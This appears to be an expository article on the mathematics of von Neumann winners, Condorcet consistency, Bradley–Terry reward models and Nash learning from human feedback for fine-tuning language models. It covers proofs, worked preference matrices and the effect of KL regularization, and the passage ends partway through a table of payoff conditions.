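# Condorcet Consistency of von Neumann Winners, and How Often Preference Data Has No Condorcet Winner

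## Pairwise preferences, Condorcet winners and von Neumann winners

A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each alternative when people compare the options two at a time. The idea comes from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions such as voting, and is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about elections in the eighteenth century. Some sets of preferences have no Condorcet winner because the majorities form a cycle, as when most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A von Neumann winner is a substitute that always exists. It is a probability distribution over the options that no option beats on average. When there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner puts all of its probability on that option.

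Since 2023 researchers have built several methods for fine-tuning language models around the von Neumann winner. One argument for them is that the trained model should vary its answers where people disagree, instead of producing one favourite every time. But Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, ties aside, the ideal solution mixes responses only if no Condorcet winner exists, so the practical value of randomizing depends on how often preference data has none.

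### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a language model has produced three responses to a prompt, a, b and c, and many people have compared them in pairs. Write P(a ≻ b) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a to b. Say 60% prefer a to b, 70% prefer a to c, and 55% prefer b to c. The preference matrix sets these numbers out, with the row option first:

| P(row ≻ column) | a | b | c |
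|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

It is often handier to work with margins. The margin of a over b is M(a, b) = 2P(a ≻ b) − 1, which is positive when a beats b, negative when a loses and zero when they tie:

| Margin | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| b | −0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| c | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0 |

The two tables carry the same information. With raw votes, the margin is simply wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. (Some authors enter a zero for pairs that nobody compared, as Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, do. An unmeasured pair then looks exactly like a tie.)

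Response a is the Condorcet winner because every entry in its row of margins is positive except the zero against itself. Any majority against each rival would be enough, even 51%. If a had tied with b and still beaten c, it would be only a weak Condorcet winner. A set of options can have several weak Condorcet winners but at most one strict Condorcet winner.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Now take three groups of equal size, each with a perfectly consistent ranking:

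| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | a | b | c |
| Group 2 | b | c | a |
| Group 3 | c | a | b |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer a to b, groups 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and groups 2 and 3 prefer c to a, each with a two-thirds majority. Every response loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner. Such a loop is called a majority cycle, and one with exactly three options is a cyclic triple. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections, long before Condorcet formalized it.

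If everybody ranks a fourth response, d, last, the cycle among a, b and c remains, and each of the three beats d. The set {a, b, c} is the top cycle (or Smith set), the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. If everybody ranks d first instead, the cycle remains, but d is a Condorcet winner and the top cycle contains only d. Counting cycles can therefore overstate how often there is no Condorcet winner. However, with finitely many options and no ties, data without a Condorcet winner always contains a cycle. A path that starts at any option and repeatedly moves to one that beats the current option never reaches an unbeaten option, so it must eventually return to one it has already visited.

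### What a single score can and cannot represent

The standard way to fine-tune a language model on comparisons like these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect pairwise judgments and fit a reward model to them, which assigns a single number to each response to a prompt. They then train the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

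The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which every preference probability follows from a difference of two scores:

P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of about 0.4 gives a 60% preference. The model cannot exactly fit even the first matrix above, which has no cycle. If 60% prefer a to b and 55% prefer b to c, the model implies that about 65% prefer a to c, whereas the matrix has 70%. No scores can reproduce the three groups' majority preferences, because they would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, a reward model can reproduce the direction of every majority if and only if the preferences contain no majority cycle.

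Even when some set of scores would reproduce the majority preferences, the fitted scores may not. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, restate a theorem that Bradley–Terry fitting, given unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for each response, ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which two people out of five rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival by three votes to two. But red beats a random rival 70% of the time and blue only 60%, so the reward model ranks red first.

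This fault is separate from the inability to represent a cycle, and it has a simpler fix than randomizing. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the individual judgments on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting. The fitted scores then rank responses by the number of majority contests they win, which puts a Condorcet winner first if one exists.

### The game behind the von Neumann winner

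The preference matrix defines a game in which two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player gains the margin of her response over her opponent's, and the opponent loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because swapping the players changes only the sign of the payoff. When the matrix has a Condorcet winner, naming it is safe. In the three-group cycle, which is rock-paper-scissors with smaller payoffs, no fixed choice is safe, because an opponent who can predict it will name the response that beats it.

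The way out is a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities with which to name each response. A von Neumann winner is a mixed strategy w whose expected margin is at least zero against every option b:

Σₐ w(a) M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every b

On average, a response drawn from w gets at least half the votes against b. The same holds if the opposing response is also drawn at random. In the three-group cycle, every margin is one third in size, and choosing each of the three responses with probability one third gives an expected margin of zero against each of them.

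In a cyclic triple, the von Neumann winner gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so the probabilities are equal only when the margins are. If a beats b by 0.2, b beats c by 0.4 and c beats a by 0.6, the probabilities are 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c. Option a gets 1/3, for example, because b beats c by 0.4 and the three margins sum to 1.2. The probabilities follow this rule because they have to make the opponent's three choices equally good.

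Such a w exists for any preference matrix because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Under this theorem, the most that the first player in a finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies can guarantee herself equals the least to which the second player can hold her. This amount is the value of the game. In a symmetric game the value is zero, because each player can guarantee whatever the other can, and they cannot both come out ahead. Some mixed strategy therefore guarantees at least zero, so it meets the definition. It is usually the only one that does. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, point out that uniqueness always holds for an odd number of voters with strict rankings, and that exceptions are negligible otherwise. The simplest exception is a tie between two options, where any mixture of the two meets the definition.

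*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar cycle to contrast the von Neumann winner with a reward model. Its population also has three types of people and three two-thirds majorities, but each type has only one firm preference and is indifferent about the other pairs. If one type shrinks from 33.3% to 30.3% of the population and the others grow equally, the von Neumann winner's probabilities shift only slightly, to 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%. The policy that maximizes the Bradley–Terry reward always gives a single response, and it switches to a different one if that type grows slightly instead of shrinking.

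### One idea under several names

Kreweras proposed the solution in 1965, and Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, arrived at it independently and studied it in more detail. Social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1993), in *The Bipartisan Set of a Tournament Game*, analysed a win-or-lose version in which only the direction of each majority counts, proved that its equilibrium is unique, and named the options that appear in it the bipartisan set. That version agrees with the margin game when there is a Condorcet winner but can differ inside a cycle: in the unequal cycle above it gives each response one third. The name "von Neumann winner" comes from Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. In a dueling-bandit problem a learner repeatedly picks two actions, such as two rankings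 of search results, and sees only which one wins. Most earlier work had assumed a Condorcet winner among the actions, and Dudík and colleagues wanted a target that did not need the assumption. (What they call the preference matrix is the table of margins.)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and co-authors with first making this equilibrium the goal of learning from human feedback. Munos and colleagues applied it to language models as Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates P(a ≻ b) directly, and then train the language model towards the equilibrium of the resulting game. A language model samples its responses, so it is already a mixed strategy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues,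 2024) calls the solution the minimax winner and uses the symmetry of the game to show that one model playing against itself is enough. The method samples several outputs, compares them in pairs, and rewards each by its share of wins. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turned self-play into a practical fine-tuning method that explicitly targets the von Neumann winner. Later methods keep the same game, including *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which stabilizes the self-play updates, and *S-SPPO* (2026), which adjusts the preference margins for how similar two responses are in meaning. Halpern and colleagues note that for one prompt, with finitely many responses and no penalty for drift from the reference model, the NLHF solution is exactly the maximal lottery.

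### Responses, models and judges

So far the options have been responses to a single prompt. Chatbot leaderboards compare whole models instead, by averaging P over many prompts. Dudík and colleagues similarly treat each policy (a rule for acting in every context) as a single option. There can be a Condorcet winner on every prompt but none among the models. If the three groups above are instead three equally common kinds of prompt, and a, b and c are three chatbots, then each prompt has a response that beats the other two, but on average the chatbots form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time.

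Khalaf and colleagues give an example in which pooling can also remove a cycle. Among users who write in English, Model 1 beats Models 2 and 3, and Model 2 beats Model 3, each by a margin of 0.6. Among users who write in Spanish, the margins are the same except that Model 3 beats Model 1, which creates a cycle. When the two groups are pooled with more than half the weight on English, Model 1 is the Condorcet winner, although the Spanish-language votes alone have none. At exactly half, Model 1 is a weak winner. With a quarter of the weight on English, the cycle remains, and the von Neumann winner puts 40% on Model 1, 20% on Model 2 and 40% on Model 3.

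For training, it matters more whether there is a Condorcet winner among the responses to each prompt than among chatbots. A model that can answer each kind of prompt differently can give the winning response to every one, and would then beat all three chatbots in the relabelled example. Leaderboard data can show whether an existing chatbot beats all the others, but not whether the responses to a typical prompt have a Condorcet winner.

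P(a ≻ b) = 0.6 might mean that 60% of people firmly prefer a, or that one judge, asked many times, picks a on 60% of the trials. The three groups show that a population's majority preferences can be cyclic even when no member's are. An individual's preferences can also be cyclic when the population's are not, since one such judge among many consistent ones need not change the majorities.

For a single judge, the usual test is weak stochastic transitivity. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, a study of monkeys choosing between amounts of reward, defines it this way: a chooser that takes a over b more than half the time, and b over c more than half the time, must also take a over c more than half the time. In *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, a critique of a study by Kalenscher and co-authors, Brown, Davis-Stober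 and Regenwetter (2015) discuss this test alongside a second model of variable choices, in which the person draws a new but consistent ranking on each occasion. A judge can fit this model and still fail the test. For example, a judge who draws each of the three groups' rankings a third of the time produces the two-thirds cycle.

Chawla and colleagues argue that language models often behave like this second kind of judge. They asked seven open-weight models to make repeated comparisons on four tasks, ranging from city populations to moral dilemmas, and found that a mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the choices better than one noisy ordering. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, however, their fit needed essentially one ordering. Where the mixture account is right, an AI judge's verdicts can form a cycle without any disagreement among people, and a method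 that randomizes in response would reproduce the judge's own variability.

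## Why a von Neumann winner selects the Condorcet winner

When there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on it. The proof is short and needs little more than the fact that swapping two options reverses the sign of their margin. Liu and colleagues give a matrix of four responses that helps in following it. Response y4 is the Condorcet winner, although it never gets more than 53% of the votes:

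| P(row ≻ column) | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y3 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| y4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The margins of y4 over the other three responses are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02.

### The proof

Let c be a Condorcet winner. We claim that choosing c with certainty is the only von Neumann winner.

If both players draw their responses from the same distribution w, the first player's expected margin is the sum of w(x) w(y) M(x, y) over all x and y. For each pair of different responses, the terms with M(x, y) and M(y, x) cancel because M(y, x) = −M(x, y). The margin of a response against itself is zero, so the sum is zero for every w. No player can therefore guarantee a positive expected margin, since the opponent may use the same distribution, and a von Neumann winner only needs an expected margin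 of at least zero against every opponent.

Choosing c with certainty meets this condition. Its expected margin against any other response b is M(c, b), which is positive because c is a Condorcet winner, and its margin against c itself is zero.

Now take any distribution w that gives c a probability below one, and let the opponent name c every time. Whenever w produces c, the margin is zero. Whenever it produces some other response x, it loses by M(c, x). The expected margin is

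−Σₓ w(x) M(c, x), summed over every x other than c.

All the margins in this sum are positive, and so is at least one of the probabilities, so the result is negative. Any such w therefore loses to c on average and cannot be a von Neumann winner. The only von Neumann winner is the distribution that puts probability 1 on c.

In the matrix above, a policy that gives each of the four responses a quarter of the time has an expected margin of −0.03 against y4. In other words, it gets 48.5% of the votes against a policy that always gives y4. That is a tiny shortfall, but the definition allows none at all. (Training methods that also penalize drift from a reference model do tolerate such shortfalls, which is one reason the guarantee weakens in practice.)

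The argument uses only the signs of the margins, so a Condorcet winner with 51% against every rival gets all the probability, just as one with 99% does. The same proof covers the win-or-lose version of the game and a version Brandl and colleagues discuss, which replaces each margin with its cube.

Language models can word the same answer in countless ways, and a slight preference for one wording can decide which response gets all the probability. If somebody adds a light paraphrase of y4 that 50.1% of people prefer to the original and that does exactly as well against the other responses, the paraphrase becomes the Condorcet winner. All the probability then moves to it, even though the substance of the answer has hardly changed. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that adding exact copies of a response does not disturb a maximal lottery, but adding near-copies can change it, however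 close they are.

### When the solution has to mix

The converse also holds if there are no ties. Suppose a von Neumann winner puts all its probability on one response x. By definition, M(x, b) is at least zero for every b. Without ties, it is positive for every b other than x, so x beats every other response and is the Condorcet winner. The von Neumann winner is therefore a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise a mixture.

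Liu and colleagues prove the result in this form. They credit Duersch and co-authors (2012) with a similar result, which says that a symmetric zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes unless it is a generalized game of rock-paper-scissors. Liu and colleagues add a proof that the equilibrium is unique. Their theorem is about Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies, one for each player, but it also applies to von Neumann winners, because a pair in a symmetric zero-sum game is an equilibrium exactly when both strategies are von Neumann winners.

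Without ties, a mixture must also contain at least three responses. If it contained only two, one would beat the other, and an opponent who always named the stronger one would beat the mixture.

Condorcet consistency can be hard on minorities. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, give an example with 900 voters and three options:

| | First | Second | Third |
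|---|---|---|---|
| 300 voters | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 300 voters | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 300 voters | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Option 1 beats each of the others by 600 votes to 300, so it gets probability one, although a third of the voters like it least. A rule that picked a voter at random and gave that voter's favourite would choose option 2 a third of the time. Liu and colleagues present mixing responses as a way for NLHF to preserve minority preferences. By the theorem, this benefit is limited to prompts without a Condorcet winner. On all other prompts, the Condorcet winner gets probability one, however large the minority is and however much it dislikes that response.

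### The weights in a three-option cycle

The simplest case where the von Neumann winner is a mixture is a cycle of three options. Suppose option 1 beats option 2 by a margin α, option 2 beats option 3 by β, and option 3 beats option 1 by γ. The winner must give all three options positive probability, since a mixture of fewer would lose to one of the three.

The expected margin of w against each of the three options must also be exactly zero. None of these margins can be negative, because w is a von Neumann winner. Their average, weighted by w, is the margin of w against itself, which is zero. Numbers that are never negative and average to zero must all be zero. This gives three equations:

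- Against option 1: γ w(3) − α w(2) = 0
- Against option 2: α w(1) − β w(3) = 0
- Against option 3: β w(2) − γ w(1) = 0

The solution is w(1) : w(2) : w(3) = β : γ : α, so each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, as in the earlier rule.

For example, suppose 60% of people prefer option 1 to option 2, 70% prefer 2 to 3, and 55% prefer 3 to 1. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, so the von Neumann winner gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. Option 2 wins by the largest margin but gets the smallest probability, because its probability depends on the margin between options 3 and 1, which is small. Its large margin over option 3 instead raises the probability of option 1, the only option that beats it.

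A Bradley–Terry reward model would instead score option 2 highest, because against a randomly drawn rival, option 2 wins 55% of the time, option 1 wins 52.5% and option 3 wins 42.5%. A policy that maximizes this score would always give option 2, even though 60% of people prefer option 1 to it.

### What ties do

If c is only a weak Condorcet winner, choosing it with certainty still never loses, so it remains a solution, but it is no longer the only one. The same cycle shows this. As the share of people who prefer option 3 to option 1 falls from 55% towards 50%, with the other two contests unchanged, the probabilities approach 2/3 for option 1, 0 for option 2 and 1/3 for option 3. At exactly 50%, option 1 is a weak Condorcet winner, and every mixture of options 1 and 3 with at least two thirds on option 1 is a solution. Just below 50%, option 1 is a strict Condorcet winner and gets all the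 probability. A shift of a few votes in one contest can therefore move the probability of option 1 from about two thirds to one. In the tied case, option 3 can hold up to a third of the probability even though 70% of people prefer option 2 to it.

Any weak Condorcet winner that is not strict also fails to be the unique solution. Moving a small amount of probability from it to a von Neumann winner among the options it ties with gives another solution. The new distribution still ties or beats each of those options, and it still beats the rest if the amount is small enough. Putting all probability on one option is therefore the unique solution if and only if that option is a strict Condorcet winner, with or without ties.

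Definitions of Condorcet consistency differ in how they treat weak winners. Brandl and colleagues call even a weak winner a Condorcet winner, and ask only that a consistent rule include it among its solutions. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, state two separate requirements, that a strict winner be the only solution and that a weak winner be one of the solutions. They also show that, for a rule that satisfies a mild continuity condition, the strict requirement implies the weak one. If one extra voter ranks the weak winner first, it becomes a strict winner and the rule must select it. The same holds if the original electorate is copied any number of times before the extra voter is added. With enough copies, that voter becomes an arbitrarily small share of the electorate, so continuity requires the weak winner to be a solution even without the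 extra voter.

*The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) explains that a zero-sum game has either one solution or infinitely many, because any mixture of two solutions is also a solution. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1997) proved that the solution is unique when every margin is an odd number of votes, which is always the case when an odd number of voters submit strict rankings. So if an even number of voters with strict rankings produces several solutions, adding one voter with any strict ranking makes the solution unique.

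When there is no Condorcet winner, the absence of ties does not guarantee a unique von Neumann winner. For example, a fourth response could have margins of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4 against the three responses in a cycle with equal margins. These sum to zero, so the fourth response breaks even against the equal mixture of the other three, and some von Neumann winners give it positive probability. Every von Neumann winner is still a mixture, so the link between mixing and the lack of a Condorcet winner still holds.

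### Why a cycle does not have to matter

The responses that lose to a Condorcet winner can form a cycle among themselves, as in the earlier example where everybody ranks d first, but the von Neumann winner still puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner. The same holds in the four-response matrix at the start of this section, where the contest is much closer. Responses y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle, since y1 beats y2 with 51%, y2 beats y3 with 51%, and y3 beats y1 with 54%. But y4 beats all three, so the von Neumann winner is y4 with probability 1. An opponent gains nothing from playing the responses in the cycle because each of them loses to y4.

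In the other direction, a missing Condorcet winner does imply a cycle if there are no ties. Liu and colleagues add that any such cycle contains a cyclic triple. Suppose a shortest cycle has more than three responses, where x1 beats x2, x2 beats x3, and so on until xr beats x1. If xr beat x2, the responses from x2 to xr would form a shorter cycle, which is impossible. So x2 beats xr, and x1, x2 and xr form a cyclic triple.

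A search for cycles therefore needs to check only groups of three. Mixing, however, depends on whether there is a cycle within the top cycle. The top cycle is the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of this set, so the set contains no cycle. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, the set has at least three members.

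### Which responses can appear in the mixture

Liu and colleagues prove that, for preferences without ties, a von Neumann winner gives no probability to any response outside the top cycle. This extends the original theorem, which covers the case where the top cycle has one member.

The proof is similar to the previous one. Suppose w sometimes produces a response outside the top cycle. If it never produces one inside, any member of the top cycle beats it. Otherwise, suppose the first player uses w and the opponent also uses w but redraws until the response lies in the top cycle. When the first player's response is also in the top cycle, both players draw from the same distribution, so the expected margin is zero. When it is outside, it loses to whatever the opponent draws. The first player's overall expected margin is therefore negative, so w is not a von Neumann winner.

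With three responses in the top cycle, all of them have positive probability. In a larger top cycle some may have none, as a second matrix from Liu and colleagues shows:

| P(row ≻ column) | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Here y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y4 and y4 beats y1, so all four responses are in the top cycle. But the only von Neumann winner gives probability 1/3 to each of y1, y2 and y3 and none to y4. As the last two rows show, y3 does exactly as well as y4 against y1 and y2 and also beats y4 directly, so there is never a reason to choose y4. The mixture gets 5/9 of the votes against y4.

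The mixture can therefore contain far fewer responses than the top cycle. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig (2014) in which the maximal lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average, with up to 30 options and under several assumptions about how preferences arise. So even without a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner may vary its answers among only a few of the many that people would accept.

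### How a reward model can miss the winner

No reward function can order every pair of responses correctly when there is a cycle. If there are no cycles or ties, a reward function that does so is easy to build. There must be a Condorcet winner, which gets the highest score. The remaining responses also have no cycle, so they have a Condorcet winner of their own, which gets the next highest score, and so on to the last response.

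Bradley–Terry fitting may not produce such scores even when they exist, as in the earlier example with red, green and blue. Liu and colleagues use the same preferences, with five labelers and options named y1, y2 and y3. The Condorcet winner is y3, but y1 has the better average rank (1.6 against 1.8) and the highest Bradley–Terry score.

To see why, consider how the scores are fitted. Training adjusts each score to make the observed judgments as likely as possible. Maura-Rivero and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues both derive the condition that holds at the optimum. For each response y,

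Σ P(y ≻ z) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))), summed over the rivals z.

The left side is the share of comparisons that y wins against each rival, summed over its rivals, and the right side is the same total as predicted by the fitted scores. The fit has to match these totals but not the win rate against each rival. A higher total requires a higher score, so the scores follow the Borda ranking and y1 scores higher than y3.

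Solving the equations for this example gives a model in which about 58% of people prefer y1 to y3, when in fact 40% do. This overestimate is offset by an underestimate of the preference for y1 over y2, which is 82% in the model but unanimous in fact. The unanimous win over y2 raises y1's score above y3's, even though most people prefer y3 to y1. Without y2 among the candidates, y3 would have the higher score.

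*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that the match between Bradley–Terry scores and overall wins depends on comparing every pair equally often. With enough extra comparisons between y1 and y3, the fit would have to closely reproduce the win rate between them, and y3 would rank first.

A cycle does not necessarily lead a reward model astray, either. In the first four-response matrix no scores can order all the pairs correctly, but y4 wins 52% of the time against a random rival, more than any other response, so it still gets the highest Bradley–Terry score. The errors are all in the order of the other three. Liu and colleagues distinguish four cases, which assume no ties, unlimited data and no penalty for drift from the reference model:

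| Preferences | Can some scores order every pair correctly? | Von Neumann winner | Policy that maximizes the Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model fits exactly | Yes | Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner |
| No cycle, but Bradley–Terry model does not fit | Yes | Condorcet winner | One response, perhaps not the Condorcet winner |
| Cycle, but a Condorcet winner exists | No | Condorcet winner | One response, perhaps not the Condorcet winner |
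| No Condorcet winner | No | Mixture of at least three responses | One response |

Randomizing makes a difference only in the last row. In the two middle rows, the von Neumann winner does better because of which single response it selects.

### Condorcet consistency without randomizing

A method can secure that advantage while giving each option a single score. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) does this for rankings of AI systems by changing the loss function, the quantity that fitting minimizes. In Bradley–Terry fitting, the penalty for a vote that contradicts the scores grows without limit as the gap between the scores widens. The paper's method, SCO, instead gives each vote a penalty between zero and one, near one if the scores clearly contradict the vote and near zero if they clearly agree with it. The total is therefore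 roughly the number of disagreements.

With this loss, a Condorcet winner always gets the highest permitted rating at the optimum. Raising its rating reduces the penalty for each vote in its favour and increases the penalty for each vote against it by the same amount. Since it has more votes for than against in every contest, the total penalty always falls. In Bradley–Terry fitting, each further increase in the score adds more penalty for the opposing votes, until raising the score no longer reduces the total. Lanctot and colleagues tested SCO on the same five-vote example. It ranked the Condorcet winner first, but Elo, the chess rating system based on the Bradley–Terry model, did not.

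But the loss is not convex, so gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the ratings in the direction that reduces the loss) may not reach the optimum. Lanctot and colleagues tried the method on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, an archive of preference data, and grouped the results by number of options. Among the sets with a Condorcet winner, the method ranked that winner first at least 92% of the time in every group with up to 500 options, but only 56% of the time with more than 500. A second version of the method has a convex loss, but it ranks the wrong option first in the five-vote example.

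When there is no Condorcet winner, any method that makes a fixed choice picks an option that loses to another. In the cycle with win rates of 60%, 70% and 55%, for example, the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes is 1, 2, 3, yet 55% of people prefer option 3 to option 1.

Randomizing also avoids a conflict between Condorcet consistency and another property, population-consistency. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters would each accept an outcome, the two together accept it as well, which seems reasonable. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule that selects options without assigning probabilities can have both properties. Brandl and Brandt (2026) note that three options and at most nine voters are enough to produce the conflict. The von Neumann winner has both properties. It is population-consistent because the merged group's margins are a weighted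 average of the two groups' margins, so a distribution with no negative expected margin in either group has none in the merged group.

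## How regularization and estimation error weaken the guarantee

The theorem applies to a game in which everyone's preferences are known and winning votes is the only aim. Training usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and it works from an estimate of people's preferences. The penalty can keep a trained model varying its answers even when one response beats all the others. An error of one percentage point in the estimate can decide whether the solution is a single response or a mixture, although such an error loses very few votes.

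### The game with a penalty

The reference model is usually the language model as it stood before this stage of training. Munos and colleagues give two reasons to stay near it: the preference model may be more accurate on the kind of responses that the reference model produces, and developers may already know the reference model to be safe. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

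KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), summed over all responses y,

which is zero when the policy π matches the reference π_ref and grows as the two move apart. A player who uses π against an opponent who uses π′ now receives

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π′, π_ref),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the equilibrium, suppose the opponent already plays the equilibrium policy π. Let P(y ≻ π) be the probability that a person prefers y to a response drawn from π. Moving a little probability onto y changes the player's payoff at the rate

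P(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − τ.

At equilibrium this rate must be the same for every response. Otherwise the player could gain by moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ).

The policy appears on both sides of this condition, so the condition doesn't give the policy directly, but Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often, but not always.

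The exponential is never zero, so every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability. The penalized solution is therefore always a mixture, even when a Condorcet winner exists.

Suppose there are only two responses, a and b, 60% of people prefer a, and the reference model produces each half the time. Whatever the policy, P(a ≻ π) exceeds P(b ≻ π) by exactly 0.1, so the probability of a is σ(0.1/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). That is about 52% at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 0.1 and more than 99.9% at τ = 0.01, compared with 100% in the exact game. Closer contests need a weaker penalty to get the same result. If only 51% prefer a, its probability reaches 73% only when τ falls to 0.01.

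Real language models choose among a very large number of responses, and the reference model may hardly ever produce the Condorcet winner. Suppose the winner gets 60% against every rival and the rivals all tie with each other. The penalized solution then multiplies the winner's odds under the reference model by exp(0.1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.01. If the reference model produces the winner once in a million responses, the trained model produces it only about 2% of the time. It would produce the winner more than half the time only if τ were below about 0.007.

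The guarantee does return as the penalty vanishes, and Liu and colleagues state their conclusions about training for this limit. The reason is that no player can gain at equilibrium by switching to a policy that always gives the Condorcet winner c. The penalty for that policy is τ log(1/π_ref(c)), so

P(c ≻ π) − 1/2 ≤ τ log(1/π_ref(c)).

The right side goes to zero as τ does. A policy that kept a fixed share of its probability on responses other than c would keep losing to c by a fixed amount, so that share must also go to zero.

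Developers cannot simply set τ as low as they like, though. For Nash-MD, the training algorithm they propose, Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the KL divergence between the solution and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). To keep the same guarantee when τ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, training needs a hundred times as many steps. (The bound is for a version that stores a separate probability for each response, and actual training may converge faster than the bound.)

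### When the penalty favours the wrong response

A strong penalty can also change which response is most likely. When τ is large, the policy stays close to the reference, so P(y ≻ π) is close to y's win rate against the reference. If the reference is uniform, ranking responses by that win rate gives the Borda order, which can place another response above the Condorcet winner.

This happens in the earlier example with five voters and three colours, where blue is the Condorcet winner and red leads the Borda order. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the solution gives blue 64% of the time, red 31% and green 5%. Once τ exceeds about 0.43, red becomes more likely than blue. That would be an unusually strong penalty, but a lopsided reference causes the same problem at a much smaller τ. If the reference model outputs green 98% of the time and the other colours 1% each, red overtakes blue at about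 τ = 0.057. Everybody prefers red to green, while only 60% prefer blue to green, so red gains more when the opponent often outputs green.

Munos and colleagues give a starker example, with a hard constraint on the policy. Response y2 is the Condorcet winner, preferred to y1 90% of the time and to y3 82% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. But the policy must give y1 exactly twice as often as y2. The best policy is then always to give y3, which is preferred to a mixture of two thirds y1 and one third y2 just over half the time (50/99). The Condorcet winner gets no probability because the policy can't give it without giving the weaker y1 twice as often. They add that a strong KL penalty could impose much the same constraint.

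### Payoffs other than the preference probability

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study another change to the game. They leave out the penalty and replace the payoff P(a ≻ b) with Ψ(P(a ≻ b)) for some function Ψ, and ask which functions preserve the useful properties of the von Neumann winner. Their conditions assume no ties, and the last two also assume that Ψ is continuous at one half:

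| Property of the solution | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Always the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| The same, and always a mixture if there is none | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
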